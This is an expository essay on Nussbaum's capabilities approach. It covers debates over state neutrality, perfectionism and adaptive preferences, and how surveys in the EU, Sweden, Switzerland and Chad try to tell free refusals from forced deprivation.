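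Rawls seems right that children should know their rights. Parents have a strong interest in sharing their faith, and children benefit from growing up in a family that believes in something. Parents can take their children to worship, teach them the language of scripture and send them to a school run by their own church. But a way of life that can survive only if its children don't know they may leave depends on withholding knowledge they are entitled to. The elders' wish for the community to continue doesn't justify that, any more than it justifies keeping their adult neighbours from voting.

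The reply is more troubling for Nussbaum when it concerns practical reason. Children learn to reflect critically on their lives by practising it, so the need to prepare them supports lessons in critical reflection even for the children of the Calvinists whom she defended against Mill. An adult may decline to examine her beliefs, but only after her school has made her do so for years. Nussbaum could distinguish between teaching a child how to question her beliefs and teaching her that she ought to question them. A careful teacher might manage to do only the first, but parents who hear the child's questions at home may not notice the difference.

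## Whether offering an option takes sides between ways of life, 2000–2017

Since 2000 several philosophers have argued that a government takes sides between ways of life when it chooses which opportunities to secure. A government that secures the ten kinds of opportunity on Nussbaum's list puts them ahead of others it could have supported, such as pilgrimage or solitude. Some people may object to this, as they might to an opera subsidy, even if every adult may ignore any item on the list and no official thinks less of those who do.

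### Good lives that lack an item

In "Perfectionism and Politics" (2000), Richard Arneson, who wanted governments to promote health itself, objected that people can live well without some of the capabilities on the list. A scholar who cares nothing for games or animals may have an excellent life, and more chances to play football or keep a dog would not improve it. In a passage that Begon (2017) quotes in *Capabilities for All?*, Arneson calls it "pointless" to provide a capability that makes nobody's life better. He complains that capability theorists oblige society to help people in ways that do them no good by their own standards.

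Begon replies that improving lives isn't capability theorists' only aim. They also think it unjust to deny someone the vote, even if she doesn't value it and would never use it. The reply is convincing about voting, because a government that disenfranchises an indifferent citizen gives her a lower standing than everyone else, but less so about opportunities that cost a lot and have little to do with anyone's standing.

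If a hermit in the mountains loses the use of his legs, he loses the capability to go down to the village for company, even if he never went. On Nussbaum's view, society then owes him a way down, perhaps a wheelchair track. If he says he would never use it, building it would be pointless, as Arneson says, but it would also be wrong to tell him that he has given up his claim to it. The government can instead promise to build the track if and when he asks. This answers much of Arneson's objection, but it doesn't help with things that a government has to provide for everybody or for nobody, such as public parks.

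### Barclay's doubt and Nussbaum's reply

If Nussbaum is to be a political liberal, she can't defend the ten capabilities on her list just by saying they make life better. In *What kind of liberal is Martha Nussbaum?*, the philosopher Linda Barclay (2003) argued that she relies on such a claim anyway. According to Sławiński's *Liberalizm Marthy C. Nussbaum* (2017), Barclay agreed that the theory was liberal but thought it rested on an ethical doctrine about the value of individual choice. Rawls called such doctrines "comprehensive" because they concern what matters in life as a whole, and he tried not to base politics on them.

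Barclay compared capabilities with Rawls's primary goods, such as income and rights, which Rawls treats only as means to whatever people think good. Nussbaum writes that capabilities have value in themselves. Someone who thinks that being able to play has value in itself has taken a position on what is good in life.

Barclay also considered friendship. Nobody can be forced to be a friend, so it makes sense for a government to provide only the opportunity. But if friendship belongs to a fully human life, someone who turns down every friend has a poorer life, which Nussbaum doesn't want to say. Barclay suspected that Nussbaum avoids saying it because she values choice most. Barclay thought she could admit this without losing much, because a comprehensive liberal can also let people freely choose a life of obedience, and could seek agreement on everyone's right to decide the purpose of their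 own life. Barclay was unimpressed by Nussbaum's hope that people will come to agree on her list, remarking that every political theorist hopes for wide support.

Nussbaum replied in the same issue that she starts from respect for people, not from autonomy. According to Sławiński, she divided the Enlightenment idea of moral autonomy into three claims: that morality does not need God, that each person is the final judge of how to live, and that people should reflect critically on their lives. She thought religious people could not accept the first two but could accept critical reflection, the only one of the three on her list, where it comes under practical reason. On primary goods, she said Barclay had relied on Rawls's early work. Rawls later tied these goods to an idea of citizens as persons, which brings them much closer to capabilities.

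The appeal to respect is a good answer in the case of the nun who has vowed obedience, but it only partly answers the point about friendship. Respect explains why a government should leave the friendless man alone, but not why the government supports opportunities for friendship rather than for solitude.

To explain that, Nussbaum turns to human dignity. Katzer (2010) argues in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum’s Political Philosophy* that her appeal to an overlapping consensus yields liberal principles only if people already understand dignity in a strongly egalitarian way. The philosophers Paul Formosa and Catriona Mackenzie go further. As Hohlfeld (2025) explains in *Pluralism, Perfectionism and Political Neutrality*, they think people of most cultures can accept the general idea of dignity, but not Nussbaum's particular version. Kantians may base dignity on reason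 alone, not bodily need. Libertarians deny that it obliges the state to provide anything, and some religious groups reject basing it on a distinctively human form of life.

A political liberal does seem entitled to assume equal standing, because people who look for fair terms with their fellow citizens already accept some version of it. Equal standing supports the vote, freedom of conscience and laws against discrimination. But it gives much less support to play or to relations with other species, where Barclay's objection still has force. In *Educating for Autonomy*, Ferracioli and Terlazzo (2014) propose a compromise in which Nussbaum's justification to adults stays political but the education she requires for children openly aims at autonomy.

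### Two taxpayers

Nelson (2008), in *From Primary Goods to Capabilities*, denies Nussbaum's claim that it is rational to want her capabilities, whatever else one wants. His examples, which Begon quotes, include a celibate who believes that sexual satisfaction is sinful but who might even have to "fund somebody else's Viagra", a misanthrope who sees no value in company, and someone who thinks, as Descartes did, that laughter expresses hatred.

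Clara and Simon are hypothetical taxpayers with the same income and equally good health. Simon has taken a vow of celibacy and considers recreation a waste of time. Each pays 200 a year, and the government divides the 400 equally among a medical clinic, elections, a sexual health service and a sports ground. Both use the clinic and vote, but only Clara uses the sexual health service and the sports ground.

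| Service | Cost | Clara's share of the use | Simon's share of the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical clinic | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Elections | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Sexual health service | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Sports ground | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 100 |

Clara and Simon each pay 200 in taxes, but Clara gets services worth 300 and Simon gets services worth 100. If the government had handed the money back, each would have had 200 to spend on the life they believe in. Nobody has made Simon do anything except pay, but his taxes have helped Clara live by her beliefs more than they have helped him live by his.

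A defender of the list can answer that Simon benefits from the services he declines, because he may change his mind. That is true, but the benefit is small if he is unlikely to. If he has a one in ten chance of leaving the religious life and using both services as much as Clara does, his expected share rises only from 100 to 110. Nussbaum's point that an ascetic gives something up only if he could have had it doesn't help much either. Simon's vow is a sacrifice only if he is free to marry, but that freedom doesn't require the state to run a sexual health service.

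Giving the money back would be unfair to some people. Suppose Clara uses a wheelchair and has to spend 100 a year to get about. With 200 in cash she would have 100 left for everything else, while Simon would have all 200. The government would treat their beliefs equally but ignore the difference between their bodies, which was Sen's complaint about resources. Nelson has found a real drawback of spending the money on capabilities, but giving cash has a drawback for Clara that looks worse, since she needs help with something that nearly every way of life requires.

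Nussbaum's abstract wording could reduce the disadvantage to Simon. A country could interpret "play" as any use of free time that people enjoy for its own sake, and maintain footpaths to shrines as well as football pitches. But legislatures decide on such interpretations, and there are usually more voters like Clara than like Simon. Even a generous interpretation leaves the headings unchanged, so someone who thinks that all recreation is idleness gains nothing from a wider choice of recreations.

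Begon makes two replies to Nelson that don't fit together well. The first is that he misdescribes the agreement Nussbaum is looking for, which is about which functionings are essential to a dignified life, not about what each citizen wants for himself. This seems to make agreement harder for Simon, who could more easily ask for an option he doesn't need than agree that a dignified life must include sexual satisfaction. Her second reply is better. She says Simon can recognise that sex matters in the lives of other reasonable people and agree that they should have opportunities for it. But if that is what he agrees to, the government can no longer tell him that sexual satisfaction is essential to every dignified life.

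### What atheists pay for religious liberty

Religious liberty seems to be a helpful precedent. Atheists pay for the police who guard synagogues and the judges who hear cases about freedom of worship, and few people think this is unfair to them. Perhaps Simon should likewise accept the sports ground.

Whether an atheist should object when a government guarantees the opportunity for religious expression depends partly on the reason the government gives. Begon contrasts two reasons it might give her. The first is that religious expression is an important human functioning and that no life without the opportunity for it has dignity. The second is that religion is part of some reasonable people's idea of a good life, so people should be free to practise it. She can accept the second reason without thinking any better of religion. The first gives her cause to feel that the government looks down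 on her, even though she never has to pray.

Religious liberty is also broader than most items on the list. It protects the right not to worship as well as the right to worship, and it favours no faith. If a government protected only Christian worship, nobody would have to attend church, but Jews and Muslims would rightly say that the state had taken sides. "Opportunities for sexual satisfaction" is a little like "opportunities for Christian worship", because it names one thing people may want and treats everyone else as declining it. Religious liberty therefore supports Nussbaum's list only if she describes the items broadly enough to include people who want something different.

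### When a custom becomes a choice

Simon might be content with half his money back, but members of some traditional communities have a complaint that no refund would settle, because an option can change a way of life even for people who decline it.

A government might open a good nursing home near a village where old people live with their eldest son and nobody thinks of this as a decision. The nursing home is meant to improve old people's health, and every family is free to ignore it. A son who keeps his mother at home would now have an alternative. She may feel grateful to him or wonder whether she is a burden, whereas before, living with him was simply what mothers did. The household would look the same to a visitor, but mother and son may understand the arrangement differently.

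In "Against the Right to Die" (1992), an essay on assisted death, the American philosopher J. David Velleman argued that a new option affects even people who turn it down. Once they have an alternative, they can carry on as they are only by choosing to, and others may ask them to justify that choice.

Sen's idea of a refined functioning leads to the same conclusion. Let *h* be living at home and *n* living in the nursing home. The mother has gone from "*h*, from {*h*}" to "*h*, from {*h*, *n*}", so anyone who agrees with Sen about fasting and starving must accept that a new option changes the lives even of those who decline it. Sen would expect the mother to be better off, other things being equal. The villagers may think she is worse off, and the notation doesn't show who is right.

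Nussbaum's remark about ascetics doesn't help here, because looking after one's mother doesn't consist in giving up the alternative. The villagers would think that a son who was proud of turning down the nursing home had misunderstood what he owed her.

The comparison with religious liberty is more useful. Where there was only one church, people belonged to it without deciding to. When the state began to tolerate others, staying became a decision too, even for people who never thought of leaving. The sociologist Peter Berger argued in *The Heretical Imperative* (1979) that this is why modern believers have to choose their religion. If the villagers' argument were a good reason to keep the nursing home closed, it would also be a reason against religious toleration, which many small communities depend on to survive.

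Rawls accepted that a just society will affect which ways of life attract followers. He thought governments could be neutral in their aims, but not in all their effects. The government in the example can meet this standard. It opened the nursing home because some old people have no son or a cruel one, not because it thinks care is better when families have chosen it. Keeping the home closed would also take a side, at the expense of those people.

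The government might still do something for the custom. Alan Patten, whose view Hohlfeld describes, treats neutrality as a strong duty that other considerations can sometimes outweigh. He would allow a state to favour a way of life in order to save it from disappearing, if this cost other people next to nothing. A small allowance for families who look after their parents at home might qualify. It would make the custom easier to afford, but nobody in the village would go back to living that way without having chosen it. The villagers have lost something real. They have no claim of justice to get it back, because they could do so only if other people went without the nursing home. (Whether the mother could in fact leave her son's house if she wanted to is a separate question.)

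### Accepting perfectionism

A defender of the list can admit that it favours some ideas of a good life and argue that governments may favour them too. Séverine Deneulin (2002), who writes on the ethics of development, and Arneson (2010) both defend this view, known as perfectionism. A perfectionist government could say openly that health, friendship and play are good for people. It could agree with Barclay that a life without friends is usually poorer, and still leave the friendless man alone because forced friendship is worthless.

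In *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, Lowry (2011) defends a milder form of perfectionism he calls "public value perfectionism". He develops it from Sen's criticism of Rawls's primary goods and argues that at least one familiar kind of liberal neutrality requires it. In an earlier paper, *Beyond Equality of What*, he argued that liberals can't answer Sen's criticism if they keep to neutrality as they usually understand it.

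If one man can't walk and another with the same income can't sing, most people believe that society owes help only to the first. A government that agrees has to judge that moving about matters more than singing. If it refuses to make any judgments of this kind, it can't distinguish a disability from a missing talent. Even a government that distributes only money has to make them if it wants to give disabled people more.

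Nussbaum objects that perfectionism insults people. In a 2011 article that Sławiński discusses, she argues that citizens have second-class status if the institutions that govern them rest on a doctrine their conscience forbids them to accept. She thinks this is true even if the government tolerates them, because it keeps telling them that they are wrong. She compares a state that promotes a secular ideal of autonomy to one with an official religion, and borrows the term "expressive subordination" for a public ranking of some people below others.

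This objection is strong when citizens disagree about the good in question. A monk may well resent a government that officially counts sexual satisfaction as part of a good life. The objection is weak in the case of walking, because almost everyone thinks it matters whether people can walk. But where nearly everyone agrees, a political liberal can appeal to that agreement and has little need for perfectionism. Perfectionists add most to the case for an item when citizens disagree about it, which is also when they are most likely to insult someone.

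### Capabilities as control

Begon tries to keep Nussbaum's list without insulting people who reject some of the options on it. She proposes defining a capability as control over an area of life rather than the opportunity to achieve a particular functioning that Nussbaum considers valuable. "Opportunities for sexual satisfaction" would become control over one's sexual life, and the capability for health would become the power to decide about one's own health, including in ways that most people consider unhealthy. Citizens would then have to agree on which areas of life people should control, but not on what is best to do in them.

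To show why the change is necessary, she gives the example of asexual people, who feel no sexual desire. They can have sex, and some do so for a partner's sake, but in at least some cases they can't get sexual satisfaction from it. A person has no real opportunity to do something she is incapable of, so on Nussbaum's wording such a woman lacks a central capability, however free and well-off she is. She can't agree that the capability is necessary for a dignified life, because she has a dignified life without it. Nussbaum therefore has to either remove the item from the list or exclude this woman from the people whose agreement she seeks.

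A treatment that produced sexual desire would give the woman the capability, and she could then decline to use it. Begon doesn't object to offering such a treatment, which some people might want, but she does object to offering it on the ground that a dignified life requires it. She quotes an asexual writer who says that "there's nothing to fix because we're not broken". Nussbaum has written that it would be good to cure a condition that prevents central functionings. However, she was discussing a woman with very severe mental disabilities, and she left open whether the same applies to deafness or Asperger's syndrome.

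If capabilities are forms of control, the asexual woman can have this one like anybody else. She may want a romantic relationship without sex, a sexual relationship for her partner's sake, or no relationship at all. She controls these decisions only if nobody pushes her into sex or treatment, and Begon suggests that education programmes might help by making asexuality better known. Begon makes a similar argument about deaf people. A government concerned only with the functioning of hearing will offer cochlear implants, while one concerned with control will also pay for interpreters and visible traffic signals.

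Lifelong celibacy is an easier case, and Begon agrees that Nussbaum can already deal with it. But Begon's version describes a monk better. On Nussbaum's wording, the state provides him with something he leaves unused for the rest of his life, whereas on Begon's he uses his capability when he takes the vow and whenever he keeps it. He also has a clearer reason to want the capability Begon describes, because it protects him from relatives who want to marry him off as well as from laws against marriage.

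Begon's proposal reduces the list's partiality but doesn't remove it. She admits that we can identify the important areas of life only by thinking about the functionings people might pursue in them. Someone still has to decide that sexuality is one of these areas and that aggression, for example, is not. Rutger Claassen and the philosopher Marcus Düwell imagine a "Humourless Warrior" who likes fighting, has no sense of humour and wonders why he must pay for other people's fun. Begon answers that martial arts clubs might deserve tax breaks as a form of play. A government could similarly support Simon's religious retreats as leisure, but neither man is guaranteed to get back as much as he pays.

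Her proposal also has consequences that many people will reject. She accepts that consenting adults should be free to undergo genital cutting or have a healthy limb removed, and she thinks Nussbaum would have to stop opposing genital cutting for such adults. She also has no answer for religious conservatives who believe that people should not control their own sexual lives. She says that liberals have to assume the value of autonomy and that she won't try to defend liberalism to non-liberals. In her view, people may use their control to choose a life in which they rarely exercise it, but they may not take control away from others. This does not help the villagers who wanted to live by custom without choosing to.

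A monk who believes that God called him to celibacy is not necessarily in the villagers' position, even if he doesn't think of his vow as exercising control over anything. Begon needs him to agree only that no bishop, parent or official should make the decision for him. A Catholic monk has good reason to agree, because under his church's own law a vow made under force or grave fear is invalid.

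## Telling a free refusal from a forced one

A government that aims at capabilities has to find out whether a person who refuses an opportunity was free to accept it. It can leave one woman alone because she could take a job and prefers to stay at home, but it should help her neighbour, whose husband would beat her for working. Asking the women may not reveal this difference, because both may say they don't want a job.

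The neighbour may even mean it. People form adaptive preferences by adjusting to poor options or unequal treatment, and someone who has adjusted completely no longer feels deprived. Nussbaum repeats Sen's example of a survey that a public health institute carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a great famine in Bengal. In it, 45.6% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". A government that assigned doctors based on these answers would have favoured the men, although widows in India tended to be worse fed and less healthy.

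### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compared such preferences to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought this happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. He suggested a test to rule it out. If a man wants to do something and is free to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped what he wants. Sen's fasting man passes this test, because he could eat.

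Nussbaum objects that people often fail the test without anything being wrong. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and many short boys hope to play professional basketball. Most of them drop these hopes when they see they can't fulfil them, and are probably better off for it. Elster's description also leaves out people who never had the wish. Jayamma, an Indian woman in Nussbaum's book, worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She didn't complain, because she took this for granted. Nussbaum concludes that we can't judge a preference only by how it arose. We also have to ask what the person has stopped wanting, or never wanted, and whether she had a right to it, which Nussbaum's list is meant to answer.

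Nussbaum's best evidence comes from a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, where she talked to severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum argues that people who gain a central capability rarely want to lose it again, which suggests that they have learned something and not merely adjusted to new surroundings.

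The women's health makes this convincing, but their not wanting to go back would prove little by itself. Converts to strict religious communities often don't want to go back either, and they too say they have learned something. Nussbaum partly allows for this, since she bases her list mainly on a separate argument about human dignity and uses desires only as secondary support.

Nussbaum also considers women who return to the veil or give up a job to stay at home. These women don't usually ask the state to take the choice away from others. Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed a campaign to make all Pakistani women wear it. Nussbaum has more trouble with women who supported general restrictions in Iran. She thinks it very unlikely that they foresaw how repressive the government would be, and she calls that government unstable,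 though it had already lasted about twenty years when she wrote. If she can explain every counterexample by saying that the women lacked information, hardly anything could count against her claim.

Nussbaum discounts adaptive preferences when deciding which capabilities belong on her list, but she doesn't want officials to inspect people's preferences. Once people have the capabilities, they may act on any desire, however they came by it, provided they harm nobody else. Officials therefore have to find out whether a housewife could take a job, not whether her contentment is authentic. That is easier to establish, though they may still have to ask what her husband would do if she tried.

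### Whether people could leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued in the 1990s that a liberal state should leave cultural communities largely alone as long as their members are free to go. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought this freedom was often worth much less to women than to men. In "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997), she warned that special rights for cultural groups can strengthen the groups' male leaders, and that much of the control over women takes place at home, where outsiders don't see it. She wanted governments to consult women, especially younger women, before granting such rights. Nussbaum shared many of these worries but thought Okin gave too little weight to what religion offers women.

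In a 2002 article, Okin explained why leaving a community is harder for women. Girls in many traditional communities get less schooling than their brothers, marry young and learn from childhood that they will depend on a man. A woman who leaves may lose her family, her home and her children. Okin added that many women want to stay, but on better terms, and that their leaders have less reason to listen to them if everyone knows these women can't leave.

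So the ability to leave matters even to people who stay. A wife who could support herself can object to how her husband treats her without risking everything. But Okin's argument doesn't show that a woman is unfree because she finds it painful to leave. Anyone who leaves a close family gives up something valuable, and a community whose members lost nothing by leaving would probably not mean much to them. A government can't remove this loss, but it can make sure that a woman who leaves has somewhere to live, some money and a fair chance of keeping her children.

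Clare Chambers, a British political philosopher, argues in *Sex, Culture, and Justice* (2008) that even if someone freely chooses a way of life, the state may have reason to stop some of its practices. Suppose a woman chooses a career in which nobody will hire her without breast implants, and she accepts the operation only because she wants the career. If the state banned implants, she could have the career without the operation, since her rivals couldn't have implants either. Chambers would let the state stop a seriously harmful practice when people accept it mainly to satisfy a social norm. She thinks Nussbaum already reasons this way about genital cutting and should do so more consistently.

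The argument is strong when people would be glad to have the benefit without the practice. It is much weaker against a nun's vow of obedience, because obedience is part of the life she chose, and a ban on such vows would change that life rather than just make it easier. The argument would have more force against a convent that refused to let a sick nun see a doctor, if she had joined to pray and put up with the refusal only because the other sisters did.

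The American philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), is less willing to assume that people who accept bad treatment have lost the ability to choose. A wife may eat less than her husband because she depends on him and angering him would be risky. She may want more food and have judged her position correctly. Khader treats a preference as suspect if it harms a person's basic well-being, she formed it in bad conditions, and we would expect her to change it in better ones. Even then, Khader thinks a development worker should examine the preference with the woman. The worker may learn that the wife needs her own income more than advice about nutrition, or that an outsider has misunderstood a harmless custom.

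Khader's approach makes officials less likely to mistake a sensible compromise for confused thinking. But it is slow, and a wife may not tell the truth to a stranger who will soon leave. It also depends on predicting what she would want in better conditions, and the surest way to check that prediction is to improve the conditions and see what she does.

### A nun, a wife and a young Amish adult

One can draw four conditions for a free refusal from this debate: the person knows about the alternatives, could bear the losses that leaving would bring, faces no threats, and could change her mind later. Nussbaum sets similar conditions for the people whose judgment about her list she trusts most. They should be able to learn about the world, free from intimidation and secure against desperate want, and others should respect them as equals. All these conditions come in degrees, so a refusal can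 be freer in some respects than in others.

A Catholic nun usually meets these conditions well. Church law requires at least a year as a novice and at least three years of temporary vows before she may bind herself for life, so she knows what she is accepting. She usually grew up outside the convent, so she also knows what she is giving up. The church can release her even from a lifelong vow, but she may not be able to afford to leave. She has no savings, and church law gives her no right to payment for her work, although it tells her order to treat her fairly. She could find a job at thirty, but at seventy she might have nothing to live on. A public pension would help her without interfering with her vow.

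When a husband keeps his wife from paid work, whether she is free to take a job depends on how he does it. If he threatens to hit her, she isn't free, even if she says she never wanted a job. If he would divorce her for working and she has no money, that alone may keep her at home. Vasanti, another woman in Nussbaum's book, always thought her husband's abuse was bad but stayed with him for years before leaving. A loan from a women's organisation later made a large difference to her life.

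A wife who believes that mothers should stay at home, and who could get a job and childcare if she wanted them, is making a free choice, but it may not stay free. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Okin described how women who put a husband's career first lose earning power during the marriage while he gains it, so he can leave much more easily than she can. A woman who freely gave up her job at twenty-five may have no real alternative at forty. Without asking any wife to justify her beliefs, the state can reduce this risk through fair divorce settlements, pension rights for years spent at home and training for women who want to return to work.

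A young Amish adult can leave more freely before baptism than after it. The Amish baptise people who are old enough to decide for themselves, usually in their late teens or early twenties. Someone who leaves before baptism breaks no vow and, in most communities, can keep seeing her family. If she leaves afterwards, the congregation will normally expel her, and its members will shun her, for example by refusing to eat at the same table. It is therefore fairly easy to decline baptism and join later, but reversing a decision to be baptised has serious personal consequences. Ministers warn candidates of this and give them a last chance to withdraw.

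Knowledge of the alternatives is harder to assess. From about sixteen, many young Amish people have several years in which their parents supervise them less. Some drive cars, own phones and go to parties, but they spend most of this time with other Amish teenagers. They may learn what it is like to break the rules but not what it is like to live and work among other people. Leaving school after the eighth grade also makes it harder to live outside the community, as it did for the children in the Wisconsin case.

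Researchers at Elizabethtown College's Young Center, which studies the Amish, estimate that about 85% or more of Amish young people eventually join the church. The substantial minority who don't join show that people can leave, and those who stay have probably known someone who left. This is evidence against the claim that the Amish simply imprison their young.

But the figure can't show how many young people join freely. Imagine two settlements in which 85 out of 100 young people join. In one, all 85 would join even if they could leave without losing anything. In the other, 30 of the 85 would rather leave but have no qualifications and can't bear to hurt their parents. A lower share wouldn't prove that people were freer either, since some might leave because their parents had thrown them out. The stricter Amish groups generally keep more of their young people than the more permissive New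 Order Amish, which could mean that strict groups inspire more commitment or that their members find it harder to leave.

A researcher would learn more by seeing what happens when leaving becomes easier. Suppose a charity began helping people earn a high school diploma after they left. If a smaller share of young people then joined, some had probably been joining because it was hard to leave without a diploma. If the share stayed the same, the lack of a diploma probably hadn't kept them there, though fear of losing their families still might have.

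### Asking people why they go without

Social scientists who measure poverty have the same problem on a much larger scale. When the sociologist Peter Townsend surveyed UK households in 1968 and 1969, he counted the common goods and activities that people lacked, including fresh meat several times a week, without considering whether they wanted them. The economist David Piachaud objected that this confuses poverty with taste, because a vegetarian doesn't eat meat either. Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley therefore asked people in 1983 whether they went without something because they couldn't afford it, which researchers call an "enforced lack".

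The European Union's annual survey of income and living conditions uses the same idea. For many items, such as a car, people can answer that they have one, can't afford one, or do without one for another reason. Only "can't afford" counts towards deprivation. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, now uses thirteen items and classes people as severely deprived if they can't afford seven or more of them.

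The question about food, by contrast, is whether the household can afford a meal with meat, chicken, fish or a vegetarian equivalent every second day. A Hindu family that never eats meat can answer yes, and so can a family that is fasting that week, because the question is about what they could buy, not what they ate. Eurostat reported that 9.5% of people in the EU lived in households that couldn't afford such a meal in 2023, and 8.5% in 2024.

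The example of a car shows that the difference in wording matters. An Amish farmer with savings has no car because his church forbids owning one. A poor man has no car but wants one. His equally poor neighbour wanted one for years, gave up hoping, and now says he isn't interested.

| Person without a car | Count everyone who has none | Ask why he has none | Ask whether he could afford one |
|---|---|---|---|
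| Amish farmer with savings | Deprived | Not deprived | Not deprived |
| Poor man who wants a car | Deprived | Deprived | Deprived |
| Poor neighbour who has stopped wanting one | Deprived | Not deprived | Deprived |

Townsend's method wrongly includes the farmer, and asking people for their reasons wrongly leaves out the neighbour. Asking what people could afford classifies all three people correctly, because the answer doesn't depend on whether they still want a car. Of the three methods, it is the closest to asking about a capability.

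Asking whether people can afford something doesn't always separate a free refusal from a forced one. A monk who has given away all his money can't afford a car, so he would count as deprived. The EU survey avoids this mistake only because it covers private households and leaves out monasteries. The question also misses obstacles other than money, such as a husband who won't let his wife drive either of the household's two cars. And one adult normally answers the food question for the whole household, so a husband may truthfully say that the family can afford proper meals even if his wife eats what he and their sons leave.

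### Poor people who say they don't want things

In a 2006 article also called "Sour Grapes", the sociologist Björn Halleröd used Swedish survey data to study whether poor people like the neighbour reduce their wants to fit their means and so say they go without by choice. Crettaz and Suter (2013), in *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators*, report that he found this problem even after researchers had refined the questions about deprivation. Kelly (2014), in *Subjective Well being and the Measurement of Poverty*, points out that anyone who distrusts happiness surveys because of adaptation should examine questions about enforced lack for the same reason.

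Suppose such a study finds that 50 out of 1,000 well-off people say they don't want a yearly holiday, and 150 out of 1,000 poor people say the same. If rich and poor have the same tastes, about 100 of the 150 have probably adapted to going without or are too embarrassed to say they can't pay, but the researcher can't tell which 100. Their tastes may also differ, because some people are poor as a result of what they value. Someone who turned down a better-paid job to care for a parent or serve a church may really not want a holiday.

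People can also describe a free choice as a forced one. The British researcher Stephen McKay pointed out in 2004 that many households that said they couldn't afford something most people considered necessary had several things most people considered unnecessary. Some of them may have meant that they preferred to spend the money on something else.

Crettaz and Suter tested for adaptation by following more than 1,300 people in an annual Swiss survey from 2006 to 2010. They counted how many years each person had been poor, meaning that their household income was below 60% of the national median. They compared people who had the same income at the end of the period, and similar education, work and families, but had been poor for different numbers of years. In one comparison they also held constant how many items people lacked. If people who had been poor for longer were then less likely to say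 that they couldn't afford the items they lacked, they had probably adapted.

The effect differed a great deal from one measure to another. Adaptation often affected measures that rely on people's own judgments, but Townsend's count, general life satisfaction and an index that Halleröd had developed all held up well. Halleröd's index gives each item *j* a weight *w*ⱼ, the share of the population who consider it necessary, and adds up the weights of the items a household can't afford:

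*D* = Σ *w*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Here *d*ⱼ is 1 if the household can't afford item *j* and 0 otherwise. If 90% of people consider a washing machine necessary and 30% consider a dishwasher necessary, a household that can afford neither scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 before the researchers rescale the result.

Townsend's count ignores people's reasons, so adaptation doesn't distort it, but it also can't distinguish the Amish farmer from the poor man. Halleröd's index is more useful here because it still leaves out people who say they go without by choice. However, the Swiss evidence for it is limited. Only 1.8% of the people in the survey, about two dozen out of 1,300, were poor in all five years, and they are the people most likely to have adapted. Crettaz and Suter also left out immigrants, because the survey used only Switzerland's national languages and reached too few of them.

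### Women's reasons in Chad

Questions about money help little when the obstacle is a husband or a mother-in-law. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2015), in *Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index*, asked people about their motives instead. Between May and July 2012, interviewers spoke to 6,232 women and 3,365 men aged fifteen or over in 4,426 households across Chad. They asked about housework, paid work, major household purchases and membership of groups. People who didn't do paid work, make purchases or belong to a group explained why not, and some of the women were also asked about feeding infants.

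For each activity, people heard a series of possible reasons and rated them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, reproduces the wording. Some reasons concern outside pressure or rewards, such as "Because that is what other people tell me to do". Others concern blame, such as not wanting others to think poorly of one. The remaining reasons concern a person's own values, such as personally thinking something right whether or not others agree. If *E*, *B* and *V* are a person's average ratings for pressure, blame and values, the standard index is:

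*R* = 3*V* − 2*E* − *B*

Scores run from −9 to 9, and a higher score means that people act more for reasons of their own. Vaz and colleagues give the example of Miriam, who finds her factory job dull and dangerous but does it for the salary and to please her family. With *E* = 4, *B* = 3 and *V* = 1, she scores 3 − 8 − 3 = −8. In Chad, people's answers about pressure and blame were too similar to separate, so Vaz and colleagues combined the two and gave them together the same weight as values.

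| Activity | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|
| Housework | 2.91 | 2.18 |
| Doing paid work | 3.72 | 2.86 |
| Not doing paid work | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Making major purchases | 4.03 | 4.05 |
| Not making major purchases | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Belonging to a group | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Not belonging to a group | 1.11 | 0.73 |

Women scored lower than men on everything except making major purchases. Household position may explain part of the difference, since all the men headed households while most of the women were wives or daughters. Women who headed a household scored higher than other women on housework and paid work. More educated men scored higher, but education made no clear difference to women's scores. Women in Muslim households scored lower on housework, paid work, group membership and feeding infants, even when Vaz and colleagues allowed for region, age and schooling. But all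 the correlations with personal and household characteristics were weak, none stronger than 0.25, so nobody could use a woman's religion to judge whether her own refusal was free.

The low scores for not doing things matter most here. Women without paid work averaged close to zero, which means they gave pressure and their own values about equal weight. This could mean many of them would work if others let them. But Vaz and colleagues warn that people may not have consciously sought such situations and may find the questions hard to answer. A woman who has never thought about taking a job may have no reason for not having one. Among the women who should have answered the questions about not working, 18.2% didn't complete them, compared with 2.8% for the questions about making purchases.

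The index also has a problem with the people this debate is about, because it measures how far they agree with what they do but not whether they could do anything else. A nun might strongly agree both that she does housework because her superior tells her to and that she personally thinks it right. If she doesn't care about blame, she has *E* = 4, *B* = 1 and *V* = 4, and scores 12 − 8 − 1 = 3. A wife who has never known any alternative might also think housework right, but feel no pressure because she has never resisted. With *E* = 1, *B* = 1 and *V* = 4, she scores 9, the highest possible.

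In a better survey, interviewers would ask about options and motives separately. They would ask whether a woman could get a job and childcare, what would happen if she tried, and only then whether she wants a job. They would speak to her alone, and return some years later to see whether any improvement in her circumstances had changed her mind. From the answers, researchers could estimate fairly well how many women in a district abstain by choice and how many are deprived. They still couldn't be sure whether a particular woman was refusing freely if she had never heard of the alternatives or was afraid to speak even in private.

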